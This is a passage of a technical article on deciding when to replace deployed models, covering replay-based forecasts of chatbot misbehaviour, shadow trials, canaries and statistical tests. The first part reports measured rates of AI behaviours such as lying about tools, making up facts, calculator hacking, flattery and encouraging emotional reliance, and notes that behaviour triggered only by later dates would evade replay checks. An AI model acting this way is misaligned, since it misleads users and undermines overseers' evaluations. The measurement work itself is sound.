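| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

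The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while the other forecast missed it. The simulation did badly on made-up facts, and without that behaviour it would have had a lower average loss than the other forecast. The largest relative error was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was about 21 times too low. It implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the real rate more than tripled. Emotional reliance, one of the behaviours closest to the problem in April 2025, rose by a factor of 2.5, while the forecast implied a small fall.

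The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed by less. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because when a rate changes by 1.5 or more, a forecast of no change is off by at least that factor. A team also can't tell before release which rates will change.

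The "no change" forecast is of little use for choosing between models because it always predicts a tie, but it is a useful baseline for accuracy. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the printed rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change".

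Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in advance, but their final numbers differ somewhat from those a release team would have had. They improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, but before anyone on the team had seen the model's real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two mistakes. One was a typing error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74, and correcting it removed an unfair advantage for the simulation. In the forecasts registered before release, the simulation did not clearly beat either "no change" (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

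### Splitting the forecast error

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations have changed or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations with it. Write $S_{\text{old}}$ for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, $S_{\text{new}}$ for its simulated rate on prefixes from its own, and $R$ for its real rate. Then

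$$\frac{S_{\text{old}}}{R}=\frac{S_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{new}}}\times\frac{S_{\text{new}}}{R}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from using older prefixes, since both of its rates use the same model and simulation. The second is the error from the simulated environment, since both of its rates use the same model and source of conversations. If the first factor were 0.5 and the second 2, the forecast would be exactly right, but only because the two errors would cancel.

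The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves users. They have since fixed this difference.

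Temporal shift was therefore not the main reason for the worst forecasts. But a factor of 2.5 would reverse many comparisons between models, and this figure comes from a single release.

Tools are a harder part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result can depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistakenly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that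 date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to outside services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the same as random guessing.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes a section of forecasts based on its own coding traffic.

### Would newer conversations help?

The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecasts came from 11 December to 31 January, and the real conversations used to check them came from 12 to 26 March. So even the newest prefix was almost six weeks older than the conversations it was supposed to represent. The researchers chose a long window to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects, but later concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

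The rates varied from week to week even while the model stayed the same. For a typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI sometimes adjusted a model's system prompt after release, so not all of the weekly variation came from users. The weekly variation supports using newer prefixes, but it is not a direct test of forecasts made from them.

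It also means that a behaviour may become more common after a promotion because users' requests have changed, not because of the new model.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 contributed by volunteers who received free access to older ChatGPT models. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

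Conversations that were about two years old were therefore still useful, though their age can't explain all of the difference in accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and that 3% contained only a greeting. They also found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, a range too wide for most decisions about replacing a model.

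Forecasts from the public data were least accurate for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these six about 37 times as large as for other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with the average error they report, a factor of 3.6, for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six. The larger figure may refer to absolute differences in rates, which tend to be bigger for common behaviours.

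Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model is being deceptive. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for deceptive behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

### What replay leaves out

In a replay, the candidate writes only one reply, and the incumbent wrote all the earlier ones. In real use, the candidate writes every reply, and each can affect what the user says next. If a flattering model praises someone's business plan in its first reply, the person's next message may be about quitting their job. An old conversation in which the incumbent raised doubts will not contain that message. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but it could for a model that affects its users more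 strongly.

The error split gives some idea of how much this mattered for GPT-5.4. Its own conversations included users' reactions to its earlier replies, so the factor of 2.5 reflects both the passage of time and users adapting to the new model. Williams and colleagues warn that the results may not hold when a model gains major new abilities, because people will then ask for things that earlier conversations don't contain. A new model can also change who uses the service and how much. HH led people to return more often, and replaying past conversations would have missed the extra conversations.

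The check after release can miss grader errors, because the same graders produce both the forecast rates and the real rates. If a grader misses half the cases of a behaviour, the two rates can agree and both be wrong. A price forecast can eventually be compared with the actual price, which no grader has to judge.

OpenAI also does not expect the method, at its present scale, to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed replies, but at 2.5 billion messages a day it would happen about 250 times daily in real use.

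Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the measured rates for this oversampling. This would make rare failures easier to find if past conversations contain something that triggers them. A model that misbehaves only on later prompts, like the ones with cutoff years, would still pass, however many past conversations were replayed.

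## A week of forward evidence before promotion: the 48-week replay

Replaying old conversations can only forecast how a new model will behave on later ones. A team that has time to wait can instead run the new model on the later data without using its output. Dutta based a promotion rule, Shadow Before Swap, on this idea and tested it on the crypto futures described earlier. Under this rule, the team still trains challengers on schedule, but promotes one only if it beats the incumbent on a week of data that arrived after the challenger was trained.

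### The algorithm

The rule makes a separate decision for each contract and random seed:

1. On a scheduled date, let the incumbent process every outcome that has arrived. Then copy all of it, including the statistics it uses to scale inputs and its queue of forecasts still waiting for outcomes.
2. Refit the copy on the preceding 28 days. The copy is now the challenger.
3. Run both models on the next week of data, but serve only the incumbent's forecasts. Each model keeps refreshing its own statistics and adjusting its own head as outcomes arrive.
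4. When the week's last outcomes are in, average the difference between the two models' log losses.
5. Promote the challenger if its average advantage is at least 0.0001. Otherwise delete it and keep the incumbent.

With $\ell_{I,i}$ and $\ell_{C,i}$ as the incumbent's and challenger's losses on forecast $i$, the average advantage over $n$ forecasts is

$$\hat v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_{I,i}-\ell_{C,i}\right)$$

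This measures $F_I-F_C$ from the gap identity directly, though only for one week. Here is an invented trial with four forecasts:

| Forecast | Incumbent's probability for the true outcome | Challenger's probability | Challenger's advantage in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 36% | 0.0282 |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 3 | 36% | 35% | −0.0282 |
| 4 | 34% | 35% | 0.0290 |

The average advantage is 0.0072, so the rule promotes the challenger. The promoted model keeps what it learned during the trial, and the next refit starts from a copy of that model.

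A real trial has up to 20,160 forecasts per contract, and the threshold is an advantage of only 0.0001, equivalent to raising the probability of the true outcome from 34.300% to 34.303%. If the per-forecast differences between the models were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.02, a challenger exactly as good as the incumbent would pass about 24% of the time. Promoting an equally good model does little harm, and Dutta presents the threshold as a practical margin, not a significance test.

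### What each comparison isolates

Dutta compared the gate with the same three policies as in the Temporal-CNN test, all starting from the same model. Delayed automatic replacement differs from the gate only in that it installs every challenger, so any difference in their losses comes from the decision to accept or reject. Comparing immediate with delayed replacement shows the effect of waiting.

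The comparison with maintenance, which never refits, matters because a gate that rejected every refit would beat automatic replacement whenever refits did more harm than good. To beat maintenance, the gate has to accept some refits that improve the forecasts.

Once two policies make different decisions, they hold different models and refit different copies. The results therefore compare the policies' whole service histories, including the later effects of each promotion.

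### Results over 48 weeks

The replay covered 22 weeks from August 2025 and the following 26 weeks, to early July 2026. It used Dutta's main network, with eight currencies, two contract types and three seeds. The table shows how much lower the gate's log loss was than each alternative's. The intervals come from resampling blocks of four weeks.

| Compared with | First 22 weeks | Next 26 weeks | All 48 weeks | 95% interval for 48 weeks |
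|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate replacement | 0.1157% | 0.1738% | 0.1472% | 0.1139% to 0.1754% |
| Delayed automatic replacement | 0.0423% | 0.1036% | 0.0755% | 0.0521% to 0.0980% |
| Maintenance | 0.0379% | 0.0470% | 0.0428% | 0.0301% to 0.0554% |

The gate promoted 114 of 528 challengers, or 21.6%.

Even with a network that suited the task, installing every refit, whether immediately or after a delay, made the forecasts worse than never refitting. The gate's loss per forecast was 0.000455 lower than maintenance's, 0.000803 lower than delayed replacement's and 0.001567 lower than immediate replacement's.

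About half of the gate's advantage over immediate replacement came from the wait alone. Dutta doesn't isolate the reason, but the challenger's head may have benefited from a week of outcomes before it entered service. In the Temporal-CNN test, though, delayed replacement did worse than immediate replacement.

These are small gains, even allowing for how hard the task is. Maintenance had a loss of about 1.063, roughly 0.035 better than guessing, and the gate added about 1.3% to that lead. Among each policy's most confident 5% of forecasts in the first 22 weeks, the gate got about 200 more right per 50,000 than immediate replacement did. Dutta does not claim that this would have made a trading profit.

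The gains were fairly steady. The gate beat maintenance in 17 of the first 22 weeks and 21 of the next 26, and it beat all three alternatives with every seed in both periods. The benefit came from comparing the models at all, since requiring a larger advantage made little difference. Full replays with thresholds from 0 to 0.0005 each beat all three alternatives, and a threshold of zero did slightly better than 0.0001 in every comparison.

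Dutta chose the rule on data from February to August 2025 and fixed it before analysing the later periods, which limits the winner's curse. Dutta had already used the second period to study maintenance, so it was not entirely fresh, but nobody had looked at the gate's results for it. An earlier test on 20 currencies over 14 weeks also favoured the gate over maintenance by 0.0270%, with an interval from 0.0044% to 0.0515%.

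Nearly all of this evidence comes from one exchange, where the currencies share many of the same shocks, so the millions of forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. The evidence also comes from a replay of past data, and the gate has not yet been tested in a live market.

As in the stress test, Dutta did not run a policy that decided promotions using the past validation week, so it is unclear how much of the gain required forward data.

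### How well one week predicted the next three

For the 288 challengers in the 26-week period, Dutta compared the advantage in the trial week with the advantage over the following three weeks. The rank correlation was 0.524, and the two advantages had the same sign in 74.0% of cases.

The 74.0% agreement in sign is less impressive than it sounds, because about 77% of challengers did worse than the incumbent in their trial. If 77% also did worse afterwards, two unrelated results would agree in sign about 65% of the time. Under the same assumption, rejecting every challenger would have been right 77% of the time, more often than following the trial. Yet the gate had a lower loss than maintenance, which is equivalent to rejecting every challenger.

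This happens because some mistakes affect the loss much more than others. Suppose three of ten challengers would each lower the loss by 0.002, five would each raise it by 0.001 and two would each raise it by 0.010. Installing all ten would raise the loss by 0.019 in total. A gate might accept two of the good challengers and two of the slightly bad ones, and reject the rest. It would be right seven times out of ten and lower the loss by 0.002. Rejecting all ten would also be right seven times out of ten, but would leave the loss unchanged.

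A weekly trial suits this kind of screening because large differences are easier to distinguish from noise than small ones. Dutta gives much the same explanation but doesn't report the size of the later gains and losses, so the calculation shows only that the screening could work this way.

### The four Temporal-CNN refits that passed

In the stress test that drove the automatic policies' losses above 12, the gate rejected 236 of 240 challengers. The gate's loss was 0.0221% higher than maintenance's, whereas on the main network it was lower by about twice that percentage.

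Rejected challengers do not change the serving model, so the entire increase in loss must come from the four that passed and their later effects. If the test covered the same 48 combinations of currency, contract type and seed, at most four of the 48 models changed, and the average loss of those that changed must have risen by about 0.003 or more. Taken together, the four promotions were unsafe, even though each challenger had beaten the serving model on a week of forward evidence.

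That is a small drawback compared with the loss of 12.65 that the gate avoided, though live monitoring would also have detected a failure that large. The gate is more useful against damage too small for an ordinary alarm to detect, and the evidence that it helps in those cases is the modest gain on the main network.

### What the wait costs

Waiting a week adds little loss while the incumbent works well. But if the market changed so much that a refit would lower the loss by 0.05, one week of waiting would add as much loss as the gate avoids in about 32 weeks compared with immediate replacement. In the intrusion-detection replays, cautious rules similarly missed large gains because the old detector was performing no better than chance.

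*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a simple rule for deciding when to retrain, which is to act when

$$P(\text{shift})>\frac{\text{cost of an unnecessary change}}{\text{cost of keeping an outdated model}}$$

If keeping an outdated model does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary change, a 5% probability of a shift is enough to justify replacing it. If it does only twice as much harm, the probability has to exceed 50%. By the same reasoning, a shorter trial may be better when the incumbent is clearly failing. An advantage of 0.05 would usually be visible within a day, and the betting rule from the intrusion-detection study allows a decision before the full sample arrives. Dutta tested trials of one, two and three weeks, but none shorter than a week. In the 26-week period, their gains over maintenance were 0.0470%, 0.0491% and 0.0414%.

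A longer trial makes more sense when the challenger is still improving. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies lenders that gain access to a new source of data. The challenger can use the new data but has few examples to learn from at first. The paper finds that the best time to train and evaluate it grows in proportion to $T^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, where $T$ is the length of the period and $\alpha$ measures how fast the challenger learns. With $\alpha=1$, a period four times as long justifies waiting twice as long.

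They also found that rules that permanently reject challengers after a noisy early test can discard good ones. Dutta's gate also deletes the challengers it rejects, but the schedule supplies a new one about a month later, so a wrong rejection does less harm.

Waiting for labels makes any trial longer. Where outcomes take years, as with mortgages, the challenger would itself be out of date before the trial ended.

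### Progressive validation in ChaCha

Both models in the trial forecast each case before they learn from it, a method called progressive validation. Dutta uses a delayed version, in which a model learns from a case only when its label becomes available. *ActDroid* (2024), a study of Android malware detection, distinguishes this from the usual version, which assumes that labels arrive immediately.

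Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ChaCha for Online AutoML*, use progressive validation to choose a model's settings while it is in use. ChaCha runs one champion and several challengers at the same time, with at most five models in the main experiments. If $L_I$ and $L_C$ are the average losses of the champion and a challenger, and $\varepsilon_I$ and $\varepsilon_C$ are their margins of uncertainty, the challenger becomes champion when

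$$L_C+\varepsilon_C<L_I-2\varepsilon_I$$

If both margins are 0.01, the challenger has to lead by more than 0.03. The margins shrink as data accumulate, and the extra $\varepsilon_I$ prevents a long series of switches for trivial gains.

This test would be far too slow for the crypto forecasts. If each margin were $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ cases, a challenger with a lead of 0.0005 would need about 36 million cases, or 34 years of data from one contract. The test is slow partly because ChaCha puts a separate margin around each model's loss, whereas Dutta averages the differences on individual forecasts, which removes much of the noise the two models share.

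The slower test lets Wu and colleagues prove guarantees about ChaCha's long-run loss. The proofs assume that all cases come independently from one unchanging source, an assumption that fails under temporal shift. ChaCha's averages also give a model's oldest cases as much weight as its newest.

The two methods also differ in when a challenger can serve users. ChaCha answers each case with the running model that has the lowest upper estimate of its loss, so a challenger can serve users before it becomes champion. Users benefit from a good challenger sooner, but they also receive a bad challenger's mistakes.

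### Canary releases

Software companies often deliberately expose part of their live traffic to a new version before releasing it fully. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial, temporary deployment that a team evaluates against the rest of the service. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, it adds one percentage point to the overall error rate. The chapter warns against replacing the whole system and comparing performance before and after, because time is one of the largest sources of change.

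A shadow trial like Dutta's exposes nobody to the new model's outputs. Google describes the software equivalent, in which the system sends a copy of the traffic to the new version and discards its responses. This is often harder to set up than a canary, and the old and new versions can still interfere with each other, for example through a shared cache.

A shadow trial also can't show how people react to the new model's output. This may not matter much for a price forecast, but ChatGPT's flattering update changed how often people came back, which a shadow trial would have missed. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using the methods in sequence, starting with offline checks, then shadow traffic, then a canary release, then full release. Dutta also expects promoted models to go through a canary release.

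Such checks can do more harm than good when most refits are improvements. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a canary in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, using 13 data streams, eight real and five with artificial changes. A retrained model first served 20% of cases and then all of them, and it stayed only if it did sufficiently better than the old one. They counted correct predictions and subtracted penalties for retraining and for returning to an old model.

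When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, adding the canary to a policy that retrained after every alarm lowered the net score on 11 of the 13 streams and raised it on one. On data about forest types, the net score was about 237,000 with no retraining and about 401,000 with retraining after every alarm. Adding the canary lowered the score of 401,000 by about 18,600, because it rejected many models that would have helped.

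The canary was also slow. With default settings, the researchers' full policy, which adds further conditions for retraining, took about 6,390 cases to get from the start of a change to the end of the canary. On a stream that reversed every 2,253 cases, the policy did worse than never retraining in 25 of 30 runs.

These results differ from Dutta's partly because the incumbents differ. Dutta's keeps adapting during the trial, whereas the one in Sadeghian and colleagues' tests does not learn between replacements, so it falls further behind while the canary runs. The crypto refits also did harm on average, so there was more to gain from rejecting them. The penalty for retraining matters too. When each retraining was penalised as heavily as 100 wrong predictions, Sadeghian and colleagues' full policy had a higher average score than retraining after every alarm on five of the 13 streams.

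## How to measure the gap before a deployment decision

A forward trial takes time, but a team can learn a good deal about the gap before starting one. It usually still has data from past releases, so it can check how much of their validation lead earlier challengers kept on later data.

A hypothetical parcel company forecasts the probability that each delivery will be late. It makes a million forecasts a week and scores them by log loss. On the latest two weeks of data, which neither model trained on, the incumbent model has a loss of 0.420 and the challenger has a loss of 0.412. The company has to decide whether the 0.008 difference justifies replacing the incumbent.

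### Replaying past release dates

The company picks six past release dates and reruns its whole pipeline at each one, including the choice of inputs, the search over settings and early stopping. It then uses data from the following four weeks to score both the resulting challenger and the incumbent of that time, with the updates the incumbent would have received.

The pipeline may use only what the company knew on each date. If outcomes arrive five days late, the last five days before a release have no labels. Databases also overwrite old values, so the company needs copies of the inputs as they stood at the time. Scoring, however, can use outcomes that were corrected later. Economists have a similar problem because statisticians revise GDP figures for years. By default, the toolkit in the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Methodology* scores forecasts against figures published 12 quarters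 after the first release.

Some hindsight will remain because the company's engineers already know which inputs proved useful and may have designed today's pipeline around past failures. The gaps measured in the replay are therefore probably a little too small.

Here are the results, with the extra gap defined as the challenger's gap minus the incumbent's:

| Past release | Validation lead | Incumbent's gap | Challenger's gap | Extra gap | Forward advantage |
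|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.011 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Mean | 0.0083 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.0023 |

The challengers lost most of their lead after release, and one of the six would have been an unsafe replacement. If the company is considering another recipe, such as a cold refit instead of a warm one, it should replay that too. But if it tries dozens of recipes, the best replay result will be partly luck.

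### Separating harder data from slow adaptation

The incumbent's average gap of 0.009 could mean that it had become outdated or that later deliveries were harder to predict. To find out which, the company can train a reference model on each later period and score it on held-out cases from that period. Suppose these reference models average 0.005 more loss than similar models trained and tested in the validation periods. Then about 0.005 of each gap comes from harder data. That leaves 0.004 for the incumbent and 0.010 for the challenger, so the challenger's extra gap is still 0.006.

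The correction therefore doesn't affect the choice between the two models, but it shows how much improved training could help. Refitting is unlikely to remove the 0.005.

Iovine and colleagues make a similar correction for accuracy. They write $A(t,\tau)$ for the accuracy at time $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$, and define

$$\text{temporal transfer ratio}=\frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

One measure of the gap is the old model's accuracy divided by that of a newly trained model on the same data. If the old model scores 72% and the new one scores 80%, the ratio is 0.9. The temporal adaptation score divides the old model's average accuracy over several later periods by the average for models trained in those periods. The stability horizon is the longest time ahead at which the ratio still meets a chosen minimum.

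They tested several training methods on satellite pictures from Wild-Time, a collection of datasets for studying change over time. These are three of the results:

| Method | Accuracy in the training period | Accuracy in later periods | Adaptation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning with a streaming classifier | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuning on each new period | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% |
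| Synaptic Intelligence, which protects important old weights | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% |

The method with the best accuracy in the training period later did much worse than the other two, and its low adaptation score shows that harder data were not the only reason. But the score is a poor way to choose a model, because it compares each method with newly trained models of its own kind. Fine-tuning had a lower score than Synaptic Intelligence even though it was more accurate in both periods.

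Two details of these metrics are unsuitable for replacement decisions. Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 when an old model beats a newly trained one, but a team needs to find those cases and should leave the ratio uncapped. Their drift horizon, which marks when accuracy has moved far enough from its level in the training period, does not correct for difficulty and counts improvements as drift.

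### Comparing the extra gap with the validation lead

By the gap identity, the new challenger's expected advantage is its lead minus the expected extra gap, or 0.008 − 0.006 = 0.002. There are only six past extra gaps, with a standard deviation of 0.0028, so an 80% range for the next one is their average plus or minus $1.476\times0.0028\times\sqrt{1+1/6}$, or about 0.0045. This gives an 80% range of −0.0025 to 0.0065 for the challenger's forward advantage, which has about a 73% chance of being positive if the future resembles the replayed periods.

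Being slightly better may not be enough, because installing a model costs something. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues set the minimum gain in accuracy at

$$\frac{\text{cost of installing the model}}{\text{cost per error}\times\text{number of predictions it will make}}$$

If installation costs $2,000, each wrong forecast costs $0.50 and the model will make four million forecasts, the challenger must lower the error rate by at least 0.1 percentage points to cover the cost of installing it. The cost of training the challenger doesn't count, because the company has already spent that money. Suppose the parcel company sets an equivalent margin of 0.001 in log loss.

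The range from −0.0025 to 0.0065 includes that margin, so the replays aren't enough to decide whether to replace the incumbent. If the lead had been 0.001, the range would have been −0.0095 to −0.0005, and the company could have kept the incumbent without a trial. A lead of 0.020 would have been twice the largest in the replays, and larger leads in the table tended to come with larger extra gaps, as the winner's curse predicts. An unusually large lead is therefore a reason to check for leakage before installing the replacement.

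### Testing the difference in a forward trial

The company runs both models on the next four weeks of deliveries but serves only the incumbent's forecasts. The challenger's weekly advantages are 0.006, −0.001, 0.004 and 0.003, an average of 0.003. To judge that average, the company needs to know how much it would vary by chance.

The standard method is the Diebold–Mariano test, named after two economists. It uses the difference between the models' losses on the same cases. With $\bar d$ as the average difference over $n$ weeks, the test statistic is

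$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\omega/n}},\qquad \omega=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the weekly differences and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ weeks apart. If good weeks for the challenger tend to follow one another, the covariances are positive and the average is less certain than if the weeks were independent.

Four weeks are too few to estimate the covariances, so the company has to assume they are zero or take them from the replays. Assuming they are zero gives a standard error of 0.0015 and a statistic of about 2.0, which is below the one-sided 5% cutoff of 2.35 for four independent weeks. The trial alone therefore does not establish that the challenger is better.

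The company's replays give a second estimate of the advantage, 0.002 with a standard error of 0.0031. If both estimates are roughly normal and independent, weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error gives a combined estimate of 0.0028 with a standard error of 0.0013. The 80% range is 0.0011 to 0.0045, which lies just above the margin of 0.001. The company can therefore promote the challenger if it accepts about a 10% chance that the advantage is below the margin. The true chance is somewhat higher, because this calculation treats the standard errors as known.

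The Giacomini–White test, also from economics, can show whether present information predicts which model will do better next. For example, the company could regress each week's difference on the previous week's difference and a weather forecast. Two models with the same average loss may differ predictably if one does better in snow, and the company might then switch between them instead of picking one. This needs far more than four weeks of data, so it is more useful on long replays. The test also compares forecasting methods, including how they estimate their parameters from a limited history, so it suits models that teams keep refitting.

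### Why a million forecasts may count as a few hundred

The standard error would have been tiny if the four million forecasts in the trial had been independent. If the difference on a single delivery has a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over a week of a million independent deliveries would have a standard error of 0.00005. But snow, strikes and holidays affect many deliveries in the same week. If these shared events make the weekly average difference vary with a standard deviation of 0.003, the differences on any two deliveries in a week have a correlation of only about 0.0036. Even with so small a correlation, a million deliveries in one week estimate the long-run average no more precisely than about 280 independent ones would, and adding another million to that week would hardly help.

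Successive weeks can also be correlated. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.3 and decays geometrically as weeks get further apart, 48 weeks provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. Dutta's 48-week replay produced up to 46 million forecasts across all contracts and seeds, but Dutta calculated intervals from four-week blocks, and 48 weeks contain only 12 non-overlapping blocks of that length.

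In block resampling, an analyst randomly draws blocks of consecutive weeks, with replacement, until they add up to the original length. The analyst averages the differences across these weeks and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Weeks within a block keep their original order, so the method preserves short-term dependence without a formula for it. Longer blocks preserve more dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from, and a four-week trial has too few for the method to work.

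### How long a trial must run

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of $\delta$ with a one-sided 5% test, a trial needs about

$$n=6.18\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent weeks, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weekly differences. With $s$ at 0.003, the parcel company would need the following:

| True advantage in log loss | Independent weeks | Neighbouring weeks correlated at 0.3 |
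|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.002 | 14 | 26 |
| 0.001 | 56 | 104 |

Very short trials need an extra week or two if the company also has to estimate $s$ from them.

Detecting a difference half as large takes a trial four times as long. The company expected an advantage of 0.002, so a conclusive trial could have taken three to six months, and by then the company would probably have trained another challenger. It could decide after four weeks only because the replays supplied some of the evidence and it accepted a risk above 5%. A shorter trial, like Dutta's, can still screen out large losses.

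A team should choose the length of the test in advance or use a rule designed for repeated checks. If it runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises to about 19%. The three-way rule from Fernández-Barrios and colleagues allows repeated checks. Under this rule, the team promotes the challenger when the lower bound on its advantage rises above zero, rejects it when the upper bound falls below zero, and otherwise defers the decision up to a fixed limit.

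### When labels are late or missing

The first outcomes to arrive can be unrepresentative. The parcel company learns about an early delivery as soon as it happens, but it has to wait until the end of the promised day to know that a parcel is late. If it scored outcomes as they came in, punctual parcels would be overrepresented. It should wait until it knows the outcome of every delivery promised for a given day, then score them together.

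If the labels will take too long, the company can estimate performance from the new inputs. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to the kinds of older labelled cases that have become more common. Suppose the challenger leads by 0.012 on urban deliveries and trails by 0.008 on rural ones. With 80% urban deliveries in the validation set, its overall lead is 0.008. If the urban share has since fallen to 60%, the reweighted lead is 0.6 × 0.012 − 0.4 × 0.008 = 0.004. The company shouldn't then subtract the full extra gap of 0.006, because the past gaps already include the effects of past changes in the mix.

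Other methods use the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its predicted answer. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If the model is right on 84% of labelled validation cases, ATC finds the confidence level that 84% of those cases exceed. If 80% of new cases exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 80%. In tests on image collections and other datasets, ATC estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods.

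Difference of confidences (DoC) uses the change in a model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy. In its simplest form, if average confidence falls from 83% to 80%, the estimated accuracy falls by the same three points, from 84% to 81%.

These estimates can fail badly when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation methods commonly assume this relation is unchanged. Suppose a strike delays parcels at random, without changing anything the model uses as input. The model's forecasts and confidence stay the same, so ATC and DoC still give 84%, even if accuracy has fallen to 60%. No method that uses only the inputs and the model's outputs can distinguish the strike from an ordinary week.

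Label-free estimates are therefore useful for detecting changes in the mix of cases and deciding which cases to label first, but on their own they are weak grounds for promoting a model. Even a few hundred labelled recent cases can reveal a failure as large as the one in the strike example, though they are too few to detect a difference of 0.002 in log loss.

### Deciding when to train a challenger

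A team can also use its past results to decide whether a refit is worth training. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a table of past models' error rates in each later period. A simple regression predicts the missing entries, including those for models nobody has trained yet, from the training date, the test date, the time between them and measures of how far the data have shifted. The method then compares the 95th percentile of the predicted total cost of retraining with the same percentile for keeping the model, so uncertain forecasts count against an option.

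Regol and colleagues' method had the lowest combined cost of errors and retraining on six of seven datasets. An earlier method, CARA, did slightly better on the seventh, which covered flight delays. Forecasts from a short history were still quite inaccurate. On electricity prices with a low retraining cost, Regol and colleagues' method retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the best schedule chosen with knowledge of the future retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%.

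*When to Retrain* (Dasari, August 2026) compared simpler policies in 3,933 runs. The data were simulated cases, network traffic and loans, all with a constructed change partway through. The table shows accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Simulated data | Network traffic | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |
| Retrain after a drift alarm | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
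| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |

Each policy could retrain only a limited number of times. The threshold policy often used up its retrainings responding to random noise before the data changed, while the drift detector missed many gradual changes. Scheduled retraining did best on average, though it did worse than both alternatives on simulated data that kept switching back and forth.

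When the deployed model also learned from every new case, the choice of retraining policy hardly mattered. On the loan data, never retraining gave 71.5% accuracy and scheduled retraining gave 70.2%. Dasari attributes the small loss to new models that had learned from a short recent period and lacked what the old model had learned. These results come from a linear classifier that received every label immediately. None of the policies included a check of the new model before installation, so the study doesn't show how much a forward trial would have helped.

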